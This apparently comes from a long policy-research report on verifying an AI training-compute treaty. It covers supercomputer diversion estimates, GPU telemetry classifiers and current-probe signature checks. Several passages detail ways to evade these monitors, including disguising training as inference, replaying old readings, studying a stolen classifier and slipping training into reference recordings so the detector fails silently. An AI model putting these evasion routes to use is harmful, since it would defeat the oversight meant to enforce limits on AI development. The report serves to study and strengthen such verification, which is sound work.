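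AMD, which sells FP64 hardware, raises further objections. TechBriefly (2026) reports that an AMD engineer argued that NVIDIA's emulation does not fully follow the floating-point standard, that small errors in intermediate steps can make results inaccurate, and that emulation needs about twice the memory for its matrices. NVIDIA's representative acknowledged gaps but replied that one of AMD's examples, the difference between positive and negative zero, matters little to most scientists.

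Poor FP64 performance no longer shows that a machine isn't meant for science, but it does give an inspector a reason to ask questions. The operator should be able to name the forecasting code, say whether it runs in 32 bits or uses emulation, and state how fast it runs on a B300. If the code needs native FP64 throughout, the purchase would be hard to explain. The inspector would have to check separately that the named code is really running. Emulation also makes busy 8-bit circuits weaker evidence of AI training, because a simulation that uses emulation keeps them busy too.

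### Supercomputers that have done both

A scientific supercomputer can also train a large AI model. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, each combining a conventional processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. The Swiss weather service runs its forecasts there. Swiss universities and the center also used up to 4,096 of the GPUs to train Apertus, an open language model released in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about six times the draft agreement's limit and almost the same size as the hidden run in the earlier example. The Apertus developers published what they were doing, but someone could have used the same hardware to train the model in secret.

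A smaller French case shows that a substantial run can take a small share of a machine's time. Jean Zay, a national machine for scientific research, has a section with 1,456 H100s. According to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), training Lucie, a language model with 7 billion parameters, took 574,564 accelerator-hours over about three months, or roughly 5% of the section's yearly capacity. Training on about 2.3 trillion tokens took around 10²³ operations, ten times the level at which the draft requires supervision. The run used only about 5% of the accelerators' peak speed. At 40%, the same hours would have allowed about 8 × 10²³ operations, close to the level at which the draft bans training. An inspector who looked only for machines spending most of their time on AI would miss a run of this size.

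Published tests on the American machines mostly show how well training scales. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has about 37,000 AMD MI250X accelerators, each of which software treats as two GPUs. Scientists have used it for detailed global climate simulations. In one of the largest published AI tests there, researchers trained a climate model with 113 billion parameters on 49,152 of those GPUs, at up to 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. This was a test of speed, and a machine that briefly reaches such a rate has not necessarily completed a large run. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports training language models with up to 220 billion parameters on Aurora, a scientific supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. The training used as many as 12,288 GPU tiles, roughly a tenth of the machine, and going from 384 tiles to 12,288 reduced efficiency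 by only about 10%.

A machine without GPUs can also train AI models. Japan's Fugaku, which has 158,976 conventional processors, runs flame simulations and has also trained a language model, Fugaku-LLM. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 380 billion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²² operations. China's newer Sunway has 102,400 nodes that are only four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in FP64. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* describes a simulation on this machine that uses neural networks, so even its declared science includes AI. In 2022 a Chinese team reported training a language model with 14.5 trillion parameters on Sunway at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, as a test of speed.

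LineShine, in Shenzhen, has since overtaken all of these in FP64. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026), the usual ranking of supercomputers, put it first at 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FP64 operations a second. TechSpot reports that it contains no GPUs. Each of its more than 20,000 nodes has two 304-core processors. Researchers have used it to simulate the electrons in a material with 100 million atoms. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes using the full system to train a neural network with 11.5 billion parameters that predicts the forces between atoms. The training ran at 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, 24% of the machine's 32-bit peak. At that speed, any run passes the draft's supervision level of 10²² operations in less than two and a half hours.

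However, a machine that ranks high isn't necessarily especially good at training. Zhai and colleagues trained their language model on 12,288 accelerators at 2.0 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, well above LineShine's rate, though they used 16-bit arithmetic.

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the best-known recent weapons-laboratory machine. TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) lists its accelerators as AMD's MI300A, and The Express Tribune (2026) says it is used to help develop and maintain the American nuclear stockpile. No large language-model training run on it appears to be public. Because most of its work is secret and the MI300A is nearly as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, this is weak evidence that none has happened.

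### How long a diverted supercomputer would need

Zhou and colleagues measured a training speed on the whole LineShine system, which makes it a good machine for estimating how much an operator would have to divert. At 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 8.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 965 days. If the operator diverts only part of the machine, the time grows in inverse proportion to the share diverted.

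| Share of LineShine diverted | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96 days | 26 years |
| 30% | 32 days | 8.8 years |
| 100% | 10 days | 2.6 years |

These times assume 24% utilization in 32-bit arithmetic. A language model could be trained in 16-bit arithmetic, which the processors also support. If that doubled the speed, every time in the table would halve, but a hidden run using 30% of the machine would still take more than four years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Under an agreement with a limit of 10²⁶, inspectors could therefore check LineShine fairly lightly, provided they also checked whether it was contributing to a run spread over several sites.

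LineShine needs close attention under the draft's limit of 10²⁴, because an operator could break the agreement by using a tenth of the machine for a little over three months, leaving the rest free for real science.

Newer hardware shortens these times considerably. Suppose a future weather center has 10,000 Rubin accelerators, and training runs at 35% of their peak 16-bit speed, about what Zhai and colleagues achieved on their largest cluster. The whole center would perform 10²⁶ operations in 83 days. A tenth of the center would need more than two years to perform that many, but only eight days to perform 10²⁴.

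## Reading the counters built into the chips

The hardware list can't rule out hidden AI training in the hall, so the inspector has to find out what the accelerators are doing. The easiest source of information is the accelerators' own telemetry, which operators already collect to keep the machines working.

### What cloud companies already record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a regulator could learn from such records. Privacy policies and six interviews with cloud companies showed that the companies already record, for billing, which hardware each customer rents and for how long. They also track power use and traffic between servers, and some record how busy each accelerator's circuits and memory are. They don't normally look at a customer's code or data. When a customer rents a "bare metal" server and controls all the software on it, even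 the accelerator readings are hard for the company to collect.

Billing records alone give only the maximum amount of training a customer could have done. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for a month could have reached the draft agreement's limit, but may have run several small jobs or left the machines idle. Readings from the hardware can narrow the possibilities. Power draw is a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to the arithmetic performed.

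Heim and colleagues also thought that companies could recognize frontier training by its pattern. They expected it to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between servers and little communication with the outside world. Customers would declare what they were running, and companies would check these declarations automatically and follow up on unclear cases.

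The evidence for this was thin in 2024. The best result Heim and colleagues cited was 95% accuracy at telling ten types of AI model apart, using more than 3,000 recorded jobs. Researchers had mostly run such jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, so real customers' work would be more varied. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government. The scheme also depends on the cloud company being independent of its customer. Many AI developers own their data centers, and for those developers Heim and colleagues suggested whistleblower schemes or direct inspections.

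### A classifier built on nine counters

Rahman and Tajdari's study, published in June 2026, is a much harder test because it includes people trying to hide training. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings from NVIDIA's standard management software: how busy the processor and its memory are, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing to and from the host computer. They took each reading once a second, which doesn't measurably slow the job. An earlier method used much more detailed counters, but reading them made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long.

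They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 workloads (their breakdown by category adds up to only 149), for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. The hardware ranged from a laptop GPU to NVIDIA's B200. Of the runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised) and 352 were inference. The remaining 185 included scientific calculations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

Their software cuts each recording into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long, and turns each window into 166 numbers, called features. Most are simple statistics, such as the average and spread of each reading. Others measure how closely power, memory use and activity resemble their values a few seconds earlier, whether power has a regular rhythm, and how much of the time the GPU is idle.

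A random forest then classifies the window. It consists of 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, learned from labeled examples. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the GPU is training. In the version meant for real use, one forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference. The second forest doesn't use absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so an operator can't disguise training as inference just by matching the levels of a typical inference job.

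The timing features are needed because an inspector can't reliably identify training just from how much arithmetic a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. This ratio is high in training, but it can also be high in other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt was almost indistinguishable from training by this measure.

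Across all the recordings, including disguised training, the classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work.

That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in the hall. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so each accelerator would raise about 88 false alarms a day, and 10,000 accelerators would raise about 880,000. The inspector would have to add up results over many windows before acting. If the errors are scattered at random, an accelerator that raises 1,000 alarms in a day is suspicious, because about 88 is normal. But the total would be misleading if the classifier kept misjudging one ordinary program, which could set off alarms all day. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one ordinary workload at a time and tested a classifier trained on the rest, average accuracy was 97.6%, but an average doesn't show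 whether the errors came from a few programs.

New hardware was less of a problem. The researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine and at least 99.4% for the B200. Many of the same programs ran on several models, so these tests show that the method transfers to new chips but don't show whether it transfers to new kinds of work. Variety in the training examples also mattered, since a classifier trained only on one consumer GPU was often less than 50% accurate on data-center GPUs.

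### Results against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari acted as both evader and detector over five rounds. In each round they designed new disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier on the new examples. By the end they had 20 families of disguise. In the fifth round, the evader also knew the internal workings of the fourth-round classifier.

The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected. For the last column, the classifier learned from examples of ordinary work and other disguises but none from the family being tested, as if an operator had invented a new disguise.

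| Round | Classifier trained on ordinary work only | Classifier also trained on other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader knows the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

A classifier trained without any disguised workloads is therefore close to useless against some disguises. Training it on some disguises greatly improves its detection of others, which averaged 95.2% without the fifth round and 92.2% with it. The 98.2% that Gargiulo and Kulp quote for unfamiliar disguises is actually the figure for the whole collection. Once the classifier had examples of a particular disguise, it detected every case of it.

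The hardest case to detect, caught 43% of the time, was fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. This is a less convenient way to build a frontier model than ordinary training, but it could matter under a ban on all training. Even that detection rate may be enough to expose a long run. If it applied to separate 30-second windows, one accelerator would trigger over 1,200 alarms a day, compared with the 88 expected from permitted work.

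That calculation assumes the operator cannot test disguises against the inspector's current classifier. When the evader in the fifth round could study the fourth-round classifier, the detection rate fell as low as 6%. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. They have published their classifier and invited others to defeat it, which helps research, but inspectors would need a version that operators have never had access to.

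Disguises also slow training. Rahman and Tajdari think the slowdown would make disguises uneconomic at frontier scale, but they leave it to future work to measure how much they would slow evaders with inside knowledge. A government that badly wanted a forbidden model might accept a slowdown that no company would.

### Does hidden training have to use more energy?

Rahman and Tajdari expect inspectors to keep an advantage because of the energy that training needs. Training a model on a given number of tokens takes three times as much arithmetic as running it on them, because of the backward pass, and they conclude that it also takes three times as much energy. An operator can spread that energy use over time or train less, but can't train the model in the usual way without the backward pass.

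The argument depends on comparing the same number of tokens, but the operator supplies that number in the hall. Suppose the chatbot handles 100 million exchanges a day and the operator declares 200 million. The invented exchanges would account for 4 × 10²² operations a day. The operator could use that capacity to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 25 days, and the total arithmetic would still match the declaration exactly.

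Training on a token takes three times the arithmetic of generating one, but not always three times the energy. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, accelerators reach 5% of their peak speed when generating text and 40% when training. On those assumptions, generating a token takes about 2.7 times as much accelerator time as training on one, despite needing only a third of the arithmetic. Even if the accelerator draws half as much power while generating, it uses more energy per token than it does in training. A more efficient chatbot would use less energy per token, so either task can use more than the other. Rahman and Tajdari cite measurements from Microsoft's data centers in which inference drew less power than training, but a job that draws less power can still use more energy if it takes longer.

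The classifier's results don't support the argument. Rahman and Tajdari added a measure of cumulative energy in the third round, but the classifier never receives a token count, and the forest that separates training from inference leaves out average power. Its success must come largely from how the readings change over time. An operator might be able to change those patterns without using any less energy.

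A hall's electricity supply still limits how much arithmetic it can do, and therefore how much training. To get a tighter limit, the inspector needs an independent count of the declared work. Outgoing traffic is one possible source, and cloud companies already meter it. But 100 million answers a day, at 500 tokens each, come to only about 225 gigabytes of text, so an operator could easily send that much extra data. If the company's own staff or coding agents use the model, there may be no outside customers to ask.

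The inspector could also require each accelerator's readings to match a recorded signature of its declared job. Kimpson argues that this is harder to evade, because the readings must resemble that job, not just look unlike training. But the operator could try to corrupt the signature by training while the inspector records it. The inspector would have to supervise the recording and then check that the declared volume of work was real, perhaps by re-running a sample.

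### What the tests left out

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs, all in one server. The hall has 1,250 such servers, and the hidden run in the earlier example would spread over many of them. The researchers expect large runs to remain easy to recognize because the accelerators have to exchange so much data. The detection rates of at least 99.6% on several GPUs support this, but they come from only four families of disguise. Rahman and Tajdari say the classifier recognizes traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server, but none of the nine counters measures that traffic. The classifier can respond only to its side effects, such as changes in power and activity. The researchers suggest adding NVLink readings to a fuller system.

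Readings taken once a second are also too sparse to follow training steps that last about a second. The hall's hidden run would update its weights every one and a half seconds. Sampled once a second, that cycle could look like a slower one of about three seconds, or largely disappear if the GPU averages its power readings. Rahman and Tajdari leave faster sampling to future work.

The test did not include a realistic version of either of the hall's declared jobs. The inference runs included large language models, but Rahman and Tajdari list services with many simultaneous users as a notable gap. The 65 scientific runs used simple calculations such as Fourier transforms and simulations of particles attracting one another. A complete weather code switches between several kinds of calculation, exchanges boundary data and regularly saves its results, and a weapons simulation may be just as varied.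 The false-alarm rate on such codes is unknown, and it could be well above 3.06%, because a large simulation repeats a cycle much as training does.

All nine GPU models in the study came from NVIDIA. Frontier and El Capitan use AMD accelerators, and LineShine has no GPUs, so inspectors there would need different counters and new examples. The evaders worked only with PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models. A state could write its own low-level code for the accelerators, which might disguise training in ways the study didn't cover.

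### Making the readings trustworthy

In the hall, the operator controls the software that the readings pass through and could use it to fake them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no sealed log of its own activity to check the readings against. If the operator replayed readings from a chatbot while the accelerators trained something else, a better classifier would not help, because the replayed readings would be genuine chatbot readings.

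Rahman and Tajdari therefore attach three conditions to using their method against an operator:

- The monitoring software must read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter, for example a protected part of the GPU's built-in software.
- The hardware must sign the readings with a secret key, and each report must include a fresh number from the inspector so that the operator can't send old readings again.
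- The hardware must check the monitoring software when it starts, including the classifier, so that the operator can't replace it with a version that calls everything inference.

Parts of this exist. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a mode in which the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. This partly meets the third condition but doesn't by itself produce a signed record of the counters. The mode is mainly meant to protect a customer's data from the machine's owner, whereas the inspector needs protection against an owner who can open and modify the machine. Monfared and colleagues point to practical, low-cost attacks on NVIDIA's confidential computing and note that NVIDIA does not claim to stop advanced physical attacks.

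O'Gara and colleagues explain why physical protection is difficult. Much of the research on tamper-resistant hardware concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards. An AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so any sealed enclosure has to let the heat out. The enclosure may also need its own power source, or someone could open it while the machine is switched off. The path from the counter to the part of the chip that signs its reading needs protection too, because an attacker could alter the reading on the way. If accelerators stay in use for about three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, unprotected ones would remain in many data halls for years after protected ones became available.

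A separate meter can provide a partial check in the meantime. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from an ordinary smart plug. For undisguised work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt that the GPU reported, so the counter was accurate. The plug also helped expose some disguises, because four kinds made the rest of the computer draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific jobs. With their own probe on the accelerator's power supply, inspectors would not have to rely on the counter.

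### Testing a GPU when nothing on the host can be trusted

Monfared and colleagues tried to check GPUs without relying on trusted counters. In their method, the inspector sends the GPU a problem it can't have prepared for and measures how long the answer takes. The answer arrives late if the GPU is busy with something else.

Researchers tested four kinds of problem on NVIDIA's T4 and H100. Three are puzzles that occupy different circuits: a search for a number with a rare property, a set of large matrix multiplications, and a long chain of calculations that must run in order. The matrix puzzle is the most relevant to AI because it uses the same circuits as a language model. Running a model at the same time delayed the answers to the puzzles, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

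The fourth kind tests memory. The inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable times, usually within two minutes of each other, the GPU must calculate an answer that depends on this data and on fresh random numbers. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection. This delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. The delay revealed a model with 72 billion parameters, which was too large to fit in memory beside the data.

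Rahman and Tajdari cite this work as a fallback for detecting training when the counters can't be trusted, but it can show only that a GPU is busy or that its memory holds something else, without identifying the workload. Monfared and colleagues used language models generating text as the competing jobs, so their experiments provide no evidence about telling training from inference. They also did not set thresholds or measure false-alarm and detection rates.

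The method would be most useful for accelerators that the operator declares idle, since an idle accelerator has no other work to delay its response. On accelerators running a chatbot, it would take up resources the chatbot could use. The puzzles use extra power and noticeably slow the model when they run continuously. The memory test barely affects speed but takes up three quarters of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory.

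Even on idle accelerators, the memory test alone would not rule out a large run. It leaves 20 gigabytes free on each H100, so 80 of them would still have the 1.6 terabytes needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters, though probably more slowly. The inspector would have to add the matrix puzzles to keep the arithmetic circuits occupied. The test also cannot distinguish one H100 from another. If the inspector tested accelerators one at a time, an idle one might solve the problem meant for a busy one, so the inspector would have to send problems to all the accelerators declared idle at the same time.

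## Measuring the current drawn by a single processor

An operator can falsify an accelerator's power reading by altering the software that reports it, but this doesn't change the current the accelerator draws. An inspector can measure that current directly with a sensor around the accelerator's supply cable. The sensor provides only one kind of measurement, compared with nine in Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry study, but it can take millions of readings a second, and none of them pass through the operator's chips or software.

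### How a current probe works

The two main studies so far used a Rogowski coil, a long, thin coil of wire that closes around a cable like a bracelet. When the current in the cable changes, its magnetic field changes too and produces a voltage in the coil:

V = M × dI/dt

Here dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes, and M is a constant that depends on the coil's shape and number of turns. A circuit called an integrator adds up the voltage over time to recover the current. The coil doesn't touch the conductor inside the cable, and according to IEEE's *Rogowski Coils (rcs)*, a flexible coil can go around equipment that is switched on.

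A steady current produces no voltage in the probe, so an accelerator drawing a constant 40 amperes would give the same reading as one drawing nothing. The probe used in both studies also responds only to fluctuations faster than 34 per second, so it can't directly measure the cycle of training steps, which last about a second each. But a working accelerator's current also has much faster fluctuations, which grow and shrink as the accelerator moves from one phase of a step to the next. Both studies calculated the strength of these fluctuations every 2 milliseconds, which reveals the slower cycle.

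An inspector's own probe needs physical protection, but not signed readings from the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest packaging that reveals tampering, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

Operators also have reason to distrust the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover AI models' designs and weights, and even users' text. To reassure operators, Baker and colleagues would let them examine a random sample of the sensors. Inspectors would read the recordings on site under the operators' supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

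Even a perfect power reading is a poor measure of how much computation took place. The energy used by one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these differences on NVIDIA A100s and calculated how much work an operator could hide from an inspector who checked only total energy. In the worst case, the upper bound was 116% of what the machine could do in its declared number format. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. They also found a schedule that hid at least 41%. With the strictest additional conditions, including the inspector re-running the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%. An inspector with only a probe therefore has to rely on the pattern of the current, which can be done in two ways.

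### Learning what training looks like

One way to detect training is to collect examples of it and of other work, and have software learn the difference. Gargiulo and Kulp tried this in September 2026 with a probe on one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at about 10 million readings a second. Of these, 680 cover 17 openly available language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters. For each model they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training: changing all the weights, changing only a small add-on, and adding up gradients over several slices of text before each update. The other 250 recordings cover 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle GPU.

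They used a pair of random forests like those in the telemetry study, with 30 features that mostly describe how the current's fluctuations are spread over high and low frequencies. None of the features depends on the overall size of the current.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on language models it had not been trained on, and it labeled 97% of the recordings correctly. A classifier that labeled every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time, because 510 of the 930 recordings were of training.

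Training stood out mainly because of the quiet optimizer update, and the phases of a step differ most clearly in fluctuations slower than 200 per second. Almost all the useful signal lies below 20,000 per second, so an inspector doesn't need such a fast probe. Reducing the rate to 38,000 readings a second lowered accuracy only to 95%. At two bytes per reading, the hall's 10,000 accelerators would then produce less than one gigabyte of data a second instead of about 200. A slower recording might also reveal less about the operator's models, though the study did not test this.

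The recordings resemble the hall's work less than the accuracy figure might suggest. The inference recordings covered only single passes over a prompt, without generating an answer, so the test never compared training with the decode phase, which takes up much of a chatbot's time. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update, and Gargiulo and Kulp shortened the training cycle of three models to ensure this. The hall's hidden run would update its weights every 1.5 seconds, so it would also meet this condition, but a run with longer steps would need longer recordings.

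### Results against disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference, using four disguises on all 17 models. The table shows the share of this training that the classifier detected. For the third column, the classifier had examples of the other disguises but not the one being tested. The ranges are 95% intervals reflecting differences among the models. The last column shows the loss in training speed compared with ordinary training of all the weights, measured on four of the models.

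| Kind of training | Detected, trained on ordinary work only | Detected, also trained on other disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | none |
| Disguise A | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Disguise B | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Disguise C | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Disguised add-on training | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

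Disguised training of a small add-on was the hardest case, as it was for Rahman and Tajdari. Its optimizer updates are very short, so they hardly change the classifier's features, which describe the whole five seconds. The added rule looks for the update itself, a brief, deep dip in the current with mostly slow fluctuations. If the rule finds such a dip in a recording that the classifier has labeled as inference, the label changes to training.

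The 98% figure doesn't show how well the classifier would do against a disguise that nobody has anticipated, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to fix a weakness they had already found. They also set the rule's threshold just high enough to avoid any new false alarms on their own recordings, but the rule did add some when they tested it on recordings they had not used to set the threshold.

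Unlike Gargiulo and Kulp's evader, the one in the telemetry study knew how the classifier worked, so the difference between the 48–88% here and the 43% there doesn't show that a fast probe works better. Gargiulo and Kulp do think the extra detail makes evasion harder, and they needed only five seconds where the telemetry study used 15 to 60.

These slowdowns would lengthen the hidden run in the earlier example from 17 or 18 days to between 24 and 57 days, though the operator could shorten it again by diverting more accelerators.

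A classifier can also misclassify permitted work that its examples don't cover. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on new recordings from the same type of GPU. The classifier that learned from disguised training labeled every recording of prompt processing as training. The one trained on ordinary work made that mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it completely missed a run in which training and inference shared the GPU. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson's version was only 91% accurate on the original recordings. Still, an inspector using a ready-made classifier would not know in advance which of these errors to expect.

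### Learning what declared work looks like

Scher and Thiergart doubted that a classifier built in one country would work on another country's chips, software and models, especially if the other country was trying to defeat it. For example, if training normally keeps a chip 40% busy and inference keeps it 20% busy, a government could halve the speed of its training to match inference, and might well accept the delay.

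Under the proposal, the inspector records sensor readings while the operator runs its usual permitted jobs on its own machines. The inspector temporarily gets access to the code to confirm what is running, and each recording becomes the signature of that job. After that, the inspector needs only the sensor readings, as long as they stay close to a recorded signature. If they do not, or if the operator introduces a new kind of job, the inspector looks at the code again.

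This exposes the operator less than permanent access to the code would. Scher and Thiergart expect a chatbot to produce much the same readings whether it answers questions about sports or about cybersecurity, so the recording could use harmless prompts. The inspectors would still see sensitive code, and might have to live on site for a while and limit contact with their home country.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might get around signatures by doing the declared work in less time while keeping its signature, then using the time saved for something else. They recommend research into whether such attacks are practical.

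### A test on one GPU

In November 2026 Kimpson published what appears to be the first test of a signature check that uses a sensor outside the chip, again with one H200 and a Rogowski coil. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings of a 168-million-parameter language model, taken at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared activities were generating answers, processing prompts and idling. Other recordings contained openly run training, five kinds of disguised training, and non-AI work.

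The detector is a one-class model, which learns from declared work alone. Kimpson used an isolation forest, which builds 500 trees that repeatedly split the examples at random. An unusual five-second window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest than one that resembles many others. The fewer splits a new window needs, the higher its score, and a window scoring above a certain threshold counts as suspicious.

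Building the detector requires two sets of recordings, one to train the forest and one to set the threshold. Together they form the reference. Kimpson chose the threshold so that 5% of the declared windows in the second set scored above it. An error in one set has different effects from an error in the other.

With a complete reference, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including all five kinds of disguise. For the main test, Kimpson ran it continuously over a day of recordings of declared inference with 192 episodes of training inserted, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. It detected all 188 episodes that remained after excluding four that the recording cut short. An alarm was already active when 47 of these began. For the other 141, the median delay between the first training step and the alarm was 3.0 seconds. Changing the threshold,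 or the number of suspicious windows needed for an alarm, caused no misses.

A three-second delay would be short enough even to enforce a ban on all training, which might require the inspector to catch a job that lasts a couple of minutes.

The single false alarm in 8.8 hours is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. The GPU spent only 28 minutes generating answers. No alarm occurred then, but with so little data the true rate during generation could still be about six an hour, and monitoring thousands of accelerators would multiply that rate. The test day included no declared prompt processing.

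Kimpson also trained a classifier on examples of training from the same GPU, and it detected the same 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms during the 28 minutes of answers, and it flagged 76% of windows on the worst disguised run. Otherwise it did about as well as the signature check. Whatever the detector, much of the benefit seems to come from recording the declared work on the GPU the inspector will monitor. The signature check has the advantage of not needing examples of training.

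Its alarms also carry less information. When the GPU ran non-AI work that the operator had not declared, the detector was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time. In the hall, the weather office could set off the same alarm by installing a new version of its forecasting code. The detector also flagged a run that performed the training steps but discarded every update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to further questions but isn't a finding of guilt.

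### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check depends entirely on its reference, which the inspector records on a machine the operator controls. Kimpson distinguishes two ways a bad reference can spoil the check. In a loud failure, the check raises alarms over declared work, so the inspector knows something is wrong. In a silent failure, it misses hidden training and raises no alarms.

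An inspector might record the reference only while the chatbot is answering, forgetting that the accelerators are sometimes idle. With such a reference, the detector still flagged hidden training, but it was also in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. This makes it useless for monitoring, but the mistake is easy to notice and correct.

But when Kimpson left idle time out of the examples the forest learned from and included it in the recordings that set the threshold, the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms. Idle windows looked unusual and scored high, which pushed the threshold above the scores for hidden training. An inspector could make this mistake in good faith.

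A dishonest operator could make the detector fail silently by training while the inspector records. Very little training is enough if it gets into the recordings that set the threshold. Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training, a minute and a half in total, to 340 windows of declared work. The detector then missed every window of the hardest hidden run, in which training and inference shared the GPU. Adding training to the forest's examples also made the detector miss training, but the amount needed depended on the kind of training. When training made up 7% of the examples, the detector no longer flagged ordinary training of all the weights, but it still caught all training of small add-ons. Training had to make up 60% of the examples before the detector missed the run that shared the GPU with inference.

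An inspector can check for silent failures by running known training on the monitored GPU and seeing whether the detector raises an alarm. This test would have immediately exposed the failure that occurred when idle time raised the threshold, because the detector then flagged only 0.17% of openly run training instead of 100%.

The same test does not reveal the minute and a half of training in the threshold recordings. With the threshold set from those recordings, the detector missed the shared run completely but still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, because ordinary training looks so different from declared work that it scores above even a raised threshold. To catch the problem, the inspector would need test jobs that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden training does. The inspector would again have to guess how the operator might hide training, which is part of the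 difficulty the signature check was meant to avoid.

Preventing a bad recording is better than detecting one afterward. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording under conditions that prevent the operator from training. How to arrange this is unsettled, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they see is the code that is running. Baker and colleagues suggest recording signatures on the inspector's own hardware. This would keep the operator away from the recording, but signatures recorded on one machine would then have to work for another, and someone might have tampered with the inspector's chips before delivery.

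The inspector also has to record on more than one day. When Kimpson built a small reference from four minutes of a single session, it flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that session. The full reference, which covered several sessions, flagged only 5 of 850 windows of answer generation recorded on four different days, and each of those 5 was the first window of its run.

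### What one GPU and a small model leave open

The hidden run in the hall would train a model about 600 times as large as Kimpson's, on thousands of accelerators that regularly wait for one another. Gargiulo and Kulp used larger models than Kimpson, but both studies used a single GPU, so neither shows how one accelerator's current behaves during a frontier training run. The waiting might make training easier to recognize by adding another regular change in the current, or it might blur the features used to recognize training on one GPU. The telemetry study's method worked across nine GPU models, which gives some hope that the current-based method will transfer to other hardware, but nobody has yet tested this with a current probe.

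The declared work was also much simpler than the hall's. A real chatbot service may run several models, with demand that changes by the hour, and a weather code moves through many kinds of calculation. The reference would have to include all of these. Kimpson did not test how much the recording effort would grow, or whether a longer list would make training easier to hide. The margin was already small with three declared activities. The threshold was 0.629, and the closest hidden run had a lowest score of 0.658. Resampling the recordings that set the threshold moved it as high as 0.641.

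None of the disguises in the November study had been adjusted to defeat the detector. A government with time to experiment on its own accelerators would be much harder to catch. The study also left out disguised add-on training, the hardest case in both earlier studies. The detection figures for most of the disguises come from recordings made while Kimpson was still developing the method. Only the false-alarm rates and the results from the day of continuous monitoring come from fresh tests.

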